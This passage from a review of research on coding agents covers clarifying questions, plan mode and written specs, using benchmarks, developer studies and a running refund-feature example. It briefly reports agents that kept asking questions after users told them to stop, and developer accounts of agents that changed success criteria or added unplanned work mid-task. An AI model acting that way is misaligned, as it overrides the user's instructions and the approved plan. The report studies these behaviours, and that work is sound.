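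The sharp drop in the pass rate exaggerates how badly the models ask questions, because an agent must fill every gap to pass. An agent that found each of four gaps independently 35% of the time would find all four in only 1.5% of attempts (0.35⁴ ≈ 0.015). The simulated human also answered "irrelevant question" unless a question targeted a specific gap, whereas a colleague might have mentioned the missing fact in reply to a broader question. Still, the models asked about little more than a third of the gaps at best.

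Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better clarifying questions, and it also solved more tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask.

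*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to build the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. The companies that make these models have since released newer ones.

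Two cheaper models also did the tasks without questions and with the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two thirds of the gap. The scores without questions are so low partly because the tests require particular input and output formats, some of which the agent could learn only from the client. A sensible program could therefore still fail the tests.

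The instructions told agents to clarify important details, so these results don't show whether the agents would have asked questions unprompted. Even with that instruction and no limit on questions, the nine models stopped after fully uncovering only 34–54% of the hidden requirements on average. Newer models evidently gain a lot from asking, but they still stop too early.

### What makes a question useful

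Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, looked for questions that are worth the user's time. They used GPT-5 to remove different kinds of information from the SWE-bench Verified issues. Across 700 incomplete versions, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, accounting for what else was missing. Descriptions of the error contributed most, with a score of 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix at 0.098. A statement of the expected behaviour scored only 0.057.

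The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The ranking also comes mostly from bug repairs, where an error message can point to the faulty code. A new feature such as refunds has no error message yet, and the expected behaviour may matter much more.

Even a question about something important doesn't help if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a command, while unanswerable ones often concerned the program's internal workings.

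Vijayvargiya and colleagues turned these findings into a reward for training an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the issue. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions, including those the model asked about other issues. Answerability is the share that can be answered from the full issue, and relevance weights each question by the estimated importance of the information it seeks. The checks run in this order, and a set of questions that fails one earns nothing for that check or any later one. This stops the model from earning points for questions whose answers are already in the issue.

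A separate coding agent then attempted 250 incomplete issues with the answers to each model's questions.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues, so the two were about equally useful, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. One user had reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit in an intermediate file or came from the typesetting program's own spacing, which few users could answer. For another issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked no unanswerable ones.

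Success fell to 32.0% when the researchers left relevance out of the reward, and to 24.4% when they left out answerability. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context window. These results only weakly support that conclusion. GPT-5 Nano's questions scored almost the same on answerability as those of the model trained without the answerability reward (0.339 and 0.341), but they raised success to 29.6%, so something else about the trained model's questions must have mattered too.

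### How late a question still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of timing by giving agents the missing information at fixed points, whether or not they had asked for it. Each point was a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The figures below are for software repairs by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

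| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| A constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Where the input comes from | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the software tasks, early information helped most, but even very late information was better than none. According to the paper's abstract, information supplied after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. That fits some of the results on other kinds of work, but none of the software results in the table. In a benchmark of short tasks with online tools, agents solved 78% of tasks when they received the missing goal 10% of the way through, 39% when they received it at 70%, and 40% when they never received it.

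Late information probably does less harm in coding because an agent can rewrite code, but it still leads to wasted work. In software repairs, wasted actions rose from 0.7 when the information came 10% of the way through the task to 10.4 when it came at 90%. Small differences between columns mean little because each row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of model and task, and some tasks were so short that all the points at which information was given coincided.

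SWE-Clar gives a stronger reason to ask early. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 26% when it could alternate between asking and coding, and 49% when it had to finish asking first. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the rates were 13% and 39%. When they could alternate, both models also answered questions about the client's requirements less accurately afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents may also have asked less thoroughly once they had begun to code, which would explain the lower scores on both measures.

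These results are compatible, because Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing fact in full, while agents in SWE-Clar had to think of the right question. HiL-Bench adds that an agent can't see many of the gaps in its instructions until it has explored its environment. Most questions are therefore best asked after the agent has read the relevant code and before it edits anything. A user who remembers a missing requirement later should still mention it.

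Agents don't reliably ask at that point by themselves. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Agents that interview the user

In everyday use, Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The software company Cosmic, citing the same study, reports that on the most complex goals Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. Baumann and colleagues' figure of about 3% covers Claude Code sessions of every difficulty, which may explain much of the difference.

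Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*. In another 35%, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 21% it gathered diagnostic information. Offering a choice can also reveal what the user wants, but these figures don't measure how many of the questions were necessary.

Some developers tell the agent to ask questions instead of waiting for it to decide to. In *My 'Grill Me' Skill Went Viral*, Pocock (2026) published a reusable instruction for the agent to "interview the user relentlessly" about a plan until the two reach a shared understanding. In the version he describes in *The /grill-me Skill* (2026), the agent asks in rounds, each containing every question that doesn't depend on an unanswered one. For refunds, the agent would first ask whether customers can get part of their money back, and in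 a later round ask how an invoice should show a partial refund. Ten questions asked in three rounds interrupt the user three times instead of ten.

A long interview before coding is consistent with the evidence on timing and with how developers already divide their effort. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) found in Reddit discussions that developers cope with supervising agents partly by concentrating on planning. But the popularity of interviews doesn't show that they lead to better software, and for a small change an interview can easily take longer than the rework it prevents.

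Users also find needless questions annoying, and some of the agents Tang and colleagues studied kept asking even when told to stop. Simply telling an agent to ask more questions can therefore replace one kind of drift with another, as Llama's 93% rate of needless questions suggests. It is safer to tell the agent which decisions need approval and let it make the rest.

### When the user has no answer

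The simulated users in these experiments have a complete set of requirements from the start, unlike many real users. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) rebuilt recorded sessions so that a simulated version of the original user could respond to a different agent. In 23 of the 58 tasks used to compare models, the user had at least one wish that arose only in a particular situation, such as after a test failed. An agent couldn't have learned of such a wish by asking at the start.

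The freelance jobs behind SWE-Clar show the same thing with real clients. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation, so nearly a third came later.

Simulated users also imitate real ones imperfectly. When Kim and colleagues had a model rate how closely simulated replies matched the real ones, their own simulator scored 53 out of 100. A simulator modelled on *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time, scored 35. Sixteen developers who read replays of their own sessions said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them and another 38% partly did. Real users may also give wrong answers. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's 4,418 replies and had the client revise 561 of them. About 300 of those 561 were originally wrong, even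 though the client had the complete requirements. The measured gains from asking are therefore probably too high.

How much the user has decided may also affect which model works best. In SWE-WhatIf, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of five models when the opening request was brief and third when it was detailed. GPT-6 Sol ranked third with brief requests and first with detailed ones. The score rewarded agents for meeting the user's goals with fewer messages. Each model attempted each task once, so the exact ranks could easily change.

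Better questions would also fail to prevent most drift, since underspecified requests caused only about 15% of the failures in Tang and colleagues' sessions. And a question can't bring out an invariant that neither side thinks of. The developer of the billing program has followed the one-customer rule for years and no longer notices it, and the agent doesn't know the rule exists. A related question, such as who will use the refund page, might happen to remind the developer. The agent is more likely to find the rule by first reading the existing queries, each of which is limited to one customer. It can then apply the restriction without asking, or propose it in a plan that the developer can correct.

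## Planning before coding and reviewing the plan

An agent can ask about a choice only if it notices the choice. A written plan can reveal a wrong choice that the agent didn't notice making, because describing a refunds table in any detail requires the agent to state how it will store the amounts. If the plan says "decimal amounts", the developer can correct that before any code depends on it.

This is the idea behind plan mode, a stage in which the agent can read but not edit, and proposes a plan for the user to approve. Developers who use it assume that a plan makes the agent more likely to succeed, that the agent does what it planned, and that a person who reads the plan catches mistakes about what the user wants. Researchers have tested the first two assumptions in controlled experiments. There is much less evidence for the third, and it comes mostly from watching developers and asking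 them what they do.

### From reading the code to approving the plan

In plan mode, the agent starts by searching the project and opening the files that the change might affect. OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, gives the model only read-only tools at this stage. The harness leaves the editing tools out of the list it sends, but it also has to restrict shell commands. Thupakula (2026) points out in *Before the First Edit?* that a rule that covers only the editing tool can miss a script or a copy command that changes the same file.

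The agent then writes its plan. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cursor, a code editor that introduced plan mode in October 2025, the agent saves the plan as a file that the developer can read, edit or approve. Claude Code and Google's Gemini tools support a similar workflow. If the developer objects, the agent revises the plan and the developer reads it again. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed repeated this process "until I'm satisfied" before handing over the work.

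After approval, the agent gets its editing tools back and carries out the plan in the same session or a new one. A new session leaves more room in the context window, but the agent starts with only what the plan contains. Suppose the developer mentioned during planning that refunds must also appear in the accounts department's monthly export. If the agent didn't add this to the plan, the requirement will be missing from the new session.

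### A plan for the refund feature

For the billing program, an agent might propose this invented plan:

- Goal: staff can refund an invoice, and customers can see past refunds.
- Files to change: the database layout, the billing module and the customer pages.
- Step 1: create a refunds table with an invoice number, a date and a decimal amount.
- Step 2: add a function that records a refund, and subtract refunds from the balance.
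- Step 3: add a page that lists refunds, newest first.
- Checks: issue a refund of 19.99 and confirm that the page shows 19.99.
- Risks: low, because the refunds table is new.

The reviewer should object to "a decimal amount" in step 1. Changing it to "an amount in whole cents" takes a few seconds. The proposed check contains the same mistake.

Step 3 leaves out the other rule, that the page should list only the refunds of the customer viewing it. A reviewer who compares the plan with the request will find nothing wrong with either step, because the request mentioned neither rule. The reviewer has to compare the plan with what they know about the program.

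A vaguer plan would have hidden even the first mistake. "Create a refunds table" is quicker to read and easier to approve, but it doesn't show how the agent will store the amounts. But a plan that spells out all the code is as hard to review as the code itself. The most useful details to include are the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what the program stores, who can see it and which existing behaviour will change.

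Plans published by developers mostly describe the work rather than the constraints on it. Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 plan files in ten of them. Of these, 54 had sections on the steps to take, 46 on the files to look at or change, and 40 on testing. Only 21 had a section on design constraints and decisions, where one would expect a rule about whole cents. The researchers classified only sections with recurring headings, so they may have missed constraints elsewhere in the files. Since 66 of the 85 files came from a single Salesforce project, the counts largely reflect one team's habits.

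Some developers in the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues studied write limits into their plans. They list things the agent should not start or rewrite, and one writes a "change contract" with the files the agent may edit, the expected behaviour and what the agent must leave alone. A list of permitted files makes some drift easy to detect, because the developer can compare it with the files the agent changed, but it doesn't protect against a bad query inside a permitted file.

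### What a plan adds to the agent's own ability

The largest experiment on the first assumption tested a very simple plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix real bugs using SWE-agent, a research harness whose instructions include the same four-step plan for every bug: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it, and check the fix. They varied the plan by removing, adding, reordering or repeating steps. They tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all of which now have much stronger successors.

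| Plan in the instructions | Bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for all four models, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No step for reproducing the bug | Fewer for all four |
| No step for checking the fix | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Extra runs of the project's existing tests | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more of a drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
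| Extra summary at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fix the bug before reproducing it | 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3, fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than having no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug out of habits learned in training. They did so less consistently when the plan listed the other steps but omitted that step. Agents may treat a plan's list of steps as complete and therefore skip any step it omits.

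DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this conclusion. When Liu and colleagues removed the step for reproducing the bug, the model produced badly formatted commands in 349 runs, often until the harness ended the attempt, so much of its drop in performance had little to do with planning. Results also varied considerably between identical runs, so they repeated the comparison using only bugs with consistent outcomes under the standard plan. The main pattern held, but DeepSeek-V3's small gain from the reordered plan disappeared.

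Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, although many of these differences were due to chance. In the cases the researchers examined, the plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first. The agent wrote a faulty test, then spent the rest of the run trying to satisfy it.

A four-step routine contains nothing about the particular bug or what the user wants. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested plans that are closer to those in plan mode, because a model writes each one for a specific task after the agent has explored the code. The PAUSE system blocks the agent's first attempt to edit the program's source code. A second model, the planner, then reads the task and everything the agent has found so far, and writes a short account of the likely cause, the code to change and the intended repair. The agent receives this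 account as a message and continues.

Plans written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of Python tasks that Qwen3-Coder-30B solved in SWE-agent from 50.2% to 65.0%. On the 45 hardest Python tasks, the share rose from 11.1% to 26.7%, and on tasks in nine other programming languages it rose from 28.3% to 43.0%. Rust was the only language in which the agent did worse with the plans, solving 16 of 43 tasks instead of 19.

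A second experiment shows where most of this gain came from. Patel and colleagues took 223 tasks that Qwen3-Coder had failed, returned the agent to a point shortly before its first edit, and let it continue with different kinds of help.

| Help before the first edit | Failed tasks then solved |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| A prompt to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% |
| A plan from another copy of Qwen3-Coder | 5.4% |
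| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 9.9% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

Here, a better diagnosis from a stronger model helped, but planning by itself added almost nothing. The study didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol writing the code itself, so we can't tell from it whether a developer with access to that model should use it for planning or give it the whole task. The study also tested self-planning under hard conditions, using a fairly small model on tasks that model had already failed once. A strong model might gain more from planning its own work.

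Plans from a weak model can also make agents perform worse. Patel and colleagues retested agents on 178 tasks that the agents had previously solved. With plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents failed 10 of the tasks, the same number as with no plan. With plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a much smaller model, they failed 26. Across all 500 Python tasks, Qwen's plans lowered the share solved from 45.6% to 43.4%.

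*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) reports a large benefit from planning, but it tested only one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which newer versions have since succeeded. The model ran in four harnesses on 100 tasks. Agent-Rigor, the harness that forces the agent to write a plan before it codes, had an average outcome score of 0.83 out of 1. A basic harness scored 0.64, and two others that add tools or manage context scored 0.72 and 0.70. Agent-Rigor also used about 12% fewer tokens than the basic harness, apparently because the agent wasted less work on failed attempts.

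However, the two researchers built Agent-Rigor themselves, and planning is only one part of the six-stage routine it enforces. If good planning caused the better results, we would also expect an agent to do better on tasks where it followed the process more carefully. Within Agent-Rigor, the correlation between process and outcome was only 0.12, which isn't statistically significant. The difference between harnesses could therefore come from something other than the plan.

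There is also evidence that planning does not always help. For example, Orlanski and colleagues' plan-first prompt led to cleaner code but no more passed stages. Together, these studies suggest that a plan helps mainly when it adds something the agent would otherwise lack, such as a check it tends to skip or a more capable model's diagnosis. A user's correction could help in the same way, since the user knows facts about the program that no planning model can work out.

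### Keeping to the plan

Once the agent starts editing, the plan is again just text in the context window, competing with error messages and file contents. To measure how closely agents followed the four-step plan, Liu and colleagues combined three numbers between 0 and 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it carried out in the planned sequence. Focus falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan didn't include. Compliance is the geometric mean of the three. An agent that reads the code, makes a fix and submits it has carried out two of four planned steps, in the right order, with nothing extra. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its focus is 1, so its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

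The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small carried out nearly every step in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no steps and often skipped some. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When the researchers told the agents to fix the bug first and reproduce it afterwards, Devstral-small often kept to its usual order.

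Successful runs didn't always follow the plan more closely than failed ones. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more in the runs that fixed the bug, but DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in its failed runs, probably because it skips steps mainly on easy bugs. The compliance score doesn't distinguish departures from the plan that are mistakes from those that are sensible adjustments.

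Reminders helped all four models fix more bugs, but they clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues say that reminders stop an agent from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. That could improve results even if the agent carries out the same steps as before. OpenDev's harness similarly inserts short reminders when particular events occur during a long session, because instructions that appear only at the start tend to lose their influence.

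None of this measures whether an agent keeps to the specific decisions in a plan the user approved. In the refund example, an agent could find the code, write a test, build the feature and check it, and score a perfect 1, while storing decimal amounts that the approved plan had ruled out.

The evidence for that kind of departure consists of developers' reports. In the Reddit discussions, developers described agents that changed the success criteria partway through or added work that wasn't in the plan. One complained of "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent builds on its own earlier assumptions with each new fix. Developers try to prevent this by dividing the plan into smaller pieces than they would for their own work and by referring back to it at every step. Some use a tool that puts the goal at the end of the context window with each new prompt. These habits resemble the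 reminders that worked in the experiment, but Park and colleagues didn't measure their effect.

### What developers do with plans

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise an agent. In a classic model of how people control machines such as autopilots, the operator first plans and then translates the plan into commands. The developers mostly did both at once, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language, which means a gap in the plan is also a gap in the agent's instructions.

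In the Reddit discussions, developers who concentrate on planning expect to supervise the agent less later. One reported that good plans let agents run "for days without interruption". Others have a second model criticise the plan, and one lets Claude and Codex exchange comments until they agree. A second model may find a technical flaw or an ambiguity, but if neither model has been given the rule about whole cents, they can easily agree on a plan that breaks it.

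These accounts come from people who chose to post about their methods, and Park and colleagues selected the threads with the most material on supervision. The discussions show that developers believe in planning, but not how often plans prevented a mistake. The researchers list the effect of planning on later corrections as something to test.

A survey gives a rough idea of who does this work. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) asked 242 people about who should do various tasks. The table shows the answers of the 171 who regularly used coding agents.

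| Task | Mainly or only the human | Both equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the work must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a spec or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Judging whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

Respondents reserved the beginning and end of the work for people and were more willing to share the planning in between with an agent. Far more of them reserved the final judgement for a person than reserved the planning, although a wrong decision takes less work to correct in a plan than in finished code. However, the question combined developing a plan with criticising it, so someone who wants the agent to write the plan and a person to review it might have answered "both equally". The sample was also far from representative, since 63%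 of those who gave a country worked in Germany.

Several respondents wrote that they plan with the AI before handing the work over to it. One works with the AI until both have "the same understanding of the problem", then lets the agent build the solution alone and reviews the result. Another repeats a cycle of chatting, planning, letting the agent run, reviewing and testing.

The published plan files show little of this back-and-forth. Only seven of the 85 changed after a developer first saved them to the project's history. Developers may have revised the others before saving them, and most people who use plan mode probably never publish their plans. It is also unclear who wrote the published plans. For 27 of the files, the saved changes listed an AI tool as co-author, but this doesn't show whether a person read the plan closely or whether the agent used it.

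None of these three studies compares similar projects with and without human review of the plan. They show that many developers read and revise plans, and that some think this saves them work, but not how many misreadings of the user's intent reviewers catch. Abubakar and colleagues call the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question. They suggest checking whether changes with a plan are accepted sooner and undone less often, after controlling for the author and the size of the change. That would test whether having a plan helps. To measure what human review adds, researchers would also have to give the same agent the same plans with and without a person's corrections, ideally using plans that contain a few known mistakes.

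PAUSE offers indirect evidence that reviewing the plan may help, since one well-informed message before the first edit changed the outcome of many tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol always read the agent's whole transcript, while a busy developer may only skim the plan.

### Cost, unread plans and late discoveries

The model's share of the cost of plan mode can be small. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans cost about $26 for 500 tasks, or roughly five cents each. A system in which a second model repeatedly reviewed the agent's work solved 67.6% of tasks instead of 65.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and its reviews cost about nine times as much as the plans.

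The developer's time matters more. The published plans averaged 876 words, which takes nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The longest had 5,227 words and would take about 22 minutes, and checking a plan against the program takes more time. For a small change, reading the finished code may be quicker. Requiring a plan can also make the result worse on routine work. On one RigorBench task, adding a login to a web application, the basic harness scored 0.82 and Agent-Rigor scored 0.53. Madiraju and Madiraju suggest that the model could already produce a standard solution, so planning didn't help.

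Developers are also more likely to approve a long plan without reading it. One of Ververs and colleagues' respondents wrote that judging an agent's code and ideas soon becomes boring, until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works." Approving a plan this way adds no protection, and the developer may then check the finished work less carefully because they already approved the plan. A shorter plan makes this less likely. It could start with decisions about data, access and existing behaviour and leave routine steps to the agent. Approving a large project one part at a time also keeps each plan short.

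The hardest objection to answer is that people and agents learn some facts only while building the software. In Patel and colleagues' recorded runs, the typical agent used 60% of its actions before its first edit to the source code, many of them to run commands and test its own small scripts. A strictly read-only plan mode wouldn't let the agent create those scripts, so it may have to plan with less evidence. Patel and colleagues found that stopping the agent earlier gave the planner too little to work with, while stopping it later meant the plan had to undo changes the agent had already built on. Letting the agent experiment in a separate copy of the project before it finishes the plan would avoid part of this problem.

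Users make late discoveries too. One developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent", and that the agent fills some gaps with guesses that become visible only in the finished work. More planning won't remove these gaps. A developer can, however, tell the agent to stop and propose a revised plan when it finds something that contradicts the approved one. For example, while adding refunds, the agent might discover that a few old invoices are in Japanese yen, which has no cents. It should then ask how to store those refunds instead of choosing a new format itself.

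## Written specifications as the reference for the work

A specification, or spec, states in writing what the software must do and how to check that it does. It can stay in use after a change is finished, whereas a plan covers only that change. Once a refund feature works, for example, nobody has much reason to reopen its plan, and an agent that edits the billing program three months later will probably never see it. That agent can still look in the spec and find the rule that customers see only their own refunds.

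In spec-driven development, a spec, a plan and a task list come before any code. Piskala (2026), in the practitioner guide *Spec-Driven Development*, treats the spec as the "source of truth" and derives the code from it. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the American insurer GEICO, calls the code "generated output".

Teams differ in how long they rely on a spec. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A spec-first team writes a spec for the task at hand and works from it. A spec-anchored team also keeps the spec and uses it when the feature changes. With spec-as-source, people edit the spec and never the code. Every approach Böckeler found was spec-first, but many left unclear how to maintain the spec afterwards.

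In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what developers actually do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec tools, and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 GitHub projects with at least ten stars and at least ten saved changes to their specs. The practice is very new, and nearly all the public spec files they found date from 2025 or later.

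### How three tools organise a spec

The tools developers have adopted most widely are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, presents Spec Kit as a workflow that turns requirements into plans, tasks and validation steps. All three keep specs as text files next to the code and are meant to be used with separate files for the design and the task list. Agarwal and colleagues compared the tools' documentation with the files that projects published.

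| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one spec covers | One change | One feature | One part of the system, plus a separate spec for each change |
| User approval | The user starts each step | Between stages | Not required |
| After the change | The team chooses whether to update old specs | The team updates the feature's spec | The tool merges the change into the lasting spec and archives it |
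| Median length in words | 1,286 | 877 | 527 for lasting specs, 334 for open changes |

Suppose the company later decides to allow refunds only within 30 days. In Kiro, the developer updates the refund spec. In OpenSpec, the developer writes a short spec for the change, and the tool merges it into the lasting refund spec. In Spec Kit, the change gets a new folder, and the team has to decide whether to correct the old spec too. If the team doesn't correct it, the two specs will conflict, and an agent that opens only the older one will get the rule wrong.

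### A clause for the refund feature

In the billing program, an invented clause about the refund page might look like this:

- **Requirement R-3:** The refund page must list the signed-in customer's refunds and no others.
- **Criterion 1:** Given that Ana and Ben each have one refund, when Ana opens the page, then she sees only her own.
- **Criterion 2:** Given that Ben has a refund and Ana has none, when Ana opens the page, then she sees an empty list.
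- **Out of scope:** reports for staff that cover all customers.

The two criteria are acceptance criteria, the stated conditions the work must meet to count as done. Testing either one requires a database with two customers, which the agent's own tests lacked, so the unrestricted query would fail both. The criteria don't mention tables or queries, so they stay valid if someone rewrites the page.

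It is harder to decide whether the rule about whole cents belongs in the spec, because a storage format is a matter of how to build the software. The spec can often leave the format out and require the right result instead. If staff refund a $19.99 invoice in full, the customer must owe $0.00. The version with decimals fails this criterion because it leaves a balance of $19.79. But if the accounts department's export reads the refunds table directly, the format itself becomes a requirement. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also counts a technical constraint as a requirement when the finished software has to satisfy it.

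The clause works only because its author remembered the one-customer rule. An agent that drafts the spec from the original request could easily leave the rule out.

### What developers write, read and revise

Most published specs include substantial detail about how to build the software. Agarwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess 1,000 of them, and estimate that 77.6% include implementation detail and that in 58.2% it fills a section or more. The instructions for OpenSpec and Spec Kit explicitly exclude it. Most of the tool makers in the interviews left it out, but most of the users included it when a task was complex or when the agent lacked access to information, such as how the company's internal systems communicate.

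Including implementation detail in a spec seems reasonable for the current task, but it makes the spec go out of date sooner. Three quarters of the specs with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. These can change whenever somebody reorganises the code, even if the software behaves the same.

Nearly all the people interviewed had agents draft their specs, and many didn't read them closely. Of the 19 participants whose reading habits the study records, seven read specs in full, seven read parts of them or skimmed, and five left most of the review to other agents. Those who read specs in full typically worked in organisations where several people review a spec together.

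Skimming a draft is risky if drafts often contain faults. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) had a second agent review the specs, plans and other working documents that Claude Code wrote for their own projects, checking each kind of document against its own fixed list of defects. In four projects with surviving reports, the agent's first review flagged 15 of 20 documents as having a problem serious enough to hold up the work. They didn't confirm that these were real defects, and an agent given a list of defects to look for may report some that aren't there.

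There is little public evidence of human review either. In the 266 projects, 98.3% of spec files have a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. People may still discuss specs in meetings that leave no trace on GitHub.

Projects also seem to leave many specs unrevised. Among OpenSpec's lasting specs, about 47% have only one saved version and 30% have three or more. Across all the files, 81.5% have only one, but that figure overstates how rarely projects revise specs. It includes OpenSpec's archived changes, which are historical records that nobody needs to update, and it misses a file's earlier history when the file moves. A spec with one version may still be accurate if the behaviour it describes hasn't changed.

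Specs also cover only some of the work. An estimated 82% of the files describe new features, and participants commonly skipped the process for bugs, small changes and urgent repairs. An urgent repair can change what the program does and leave the spec out of date.

### Which kinds of spec help

Developers can write the same requirements as ordinary paragraphs, diagrams or something close to code. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested whether the format matters. Six models built a small task-management service from a design with seven components, 25 web operations and six strict rules, such as a ban on one service calling another directly. Each model made three attempts with each of five formats, including prose, diagrams with numbered rules, and "contracts" that define every function and data type in TypeScript. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the code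 from 1 to 10 without seeing which format the agent had used.

The specification's format made little difference when Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code. Its average scores for the different formats ranged from 8.33 to 8.50, while its individual attempts ranged from 7.25 to 9.50. Prose used 433,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 1,060,000 for diagrams with rules. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, implemented only 33% of the operations from prose but all of them from the TypeScript contracts.

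The results only loosely support Canedo's conclusion that structured specs help weaker models most. GPT-5-mini's scores varied by 0.83 points between formats, slightly less than the 0.92 for the stronger GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored unusually low (4.50) with the TypeScript contracts, although the same format had tripled Flash's coverage. Canedo designed the five versions to contain the same information, but exact function definitions probably leave less to interpret than a paragraph does, so precision may explain part of the gain. All six models now have stronger successors, and developers using those can probably write their specs in plain prose.

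What the spec contains may matter more than its format. Claudino and colleagues scored the specs, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, drawn mainly from an international standard for software requirements. They then studied the best examples of each quality and derived 40 practices, which they call EPIC. Several address the gaps that agents otherwise fill by guessing:

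- Give measurable limits. One project required query results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices".
- Write "must" for obligations. One developer's team avoids "should" because an agent may treat it as optional.
- Mark undecided points, for example with "NEEDS CLARIFICATION", so that the agent doesn't settle them silently.
- State what is out of scope and what should happen when something fails.
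- Use the same terms in the spec, the plan and the tasks.

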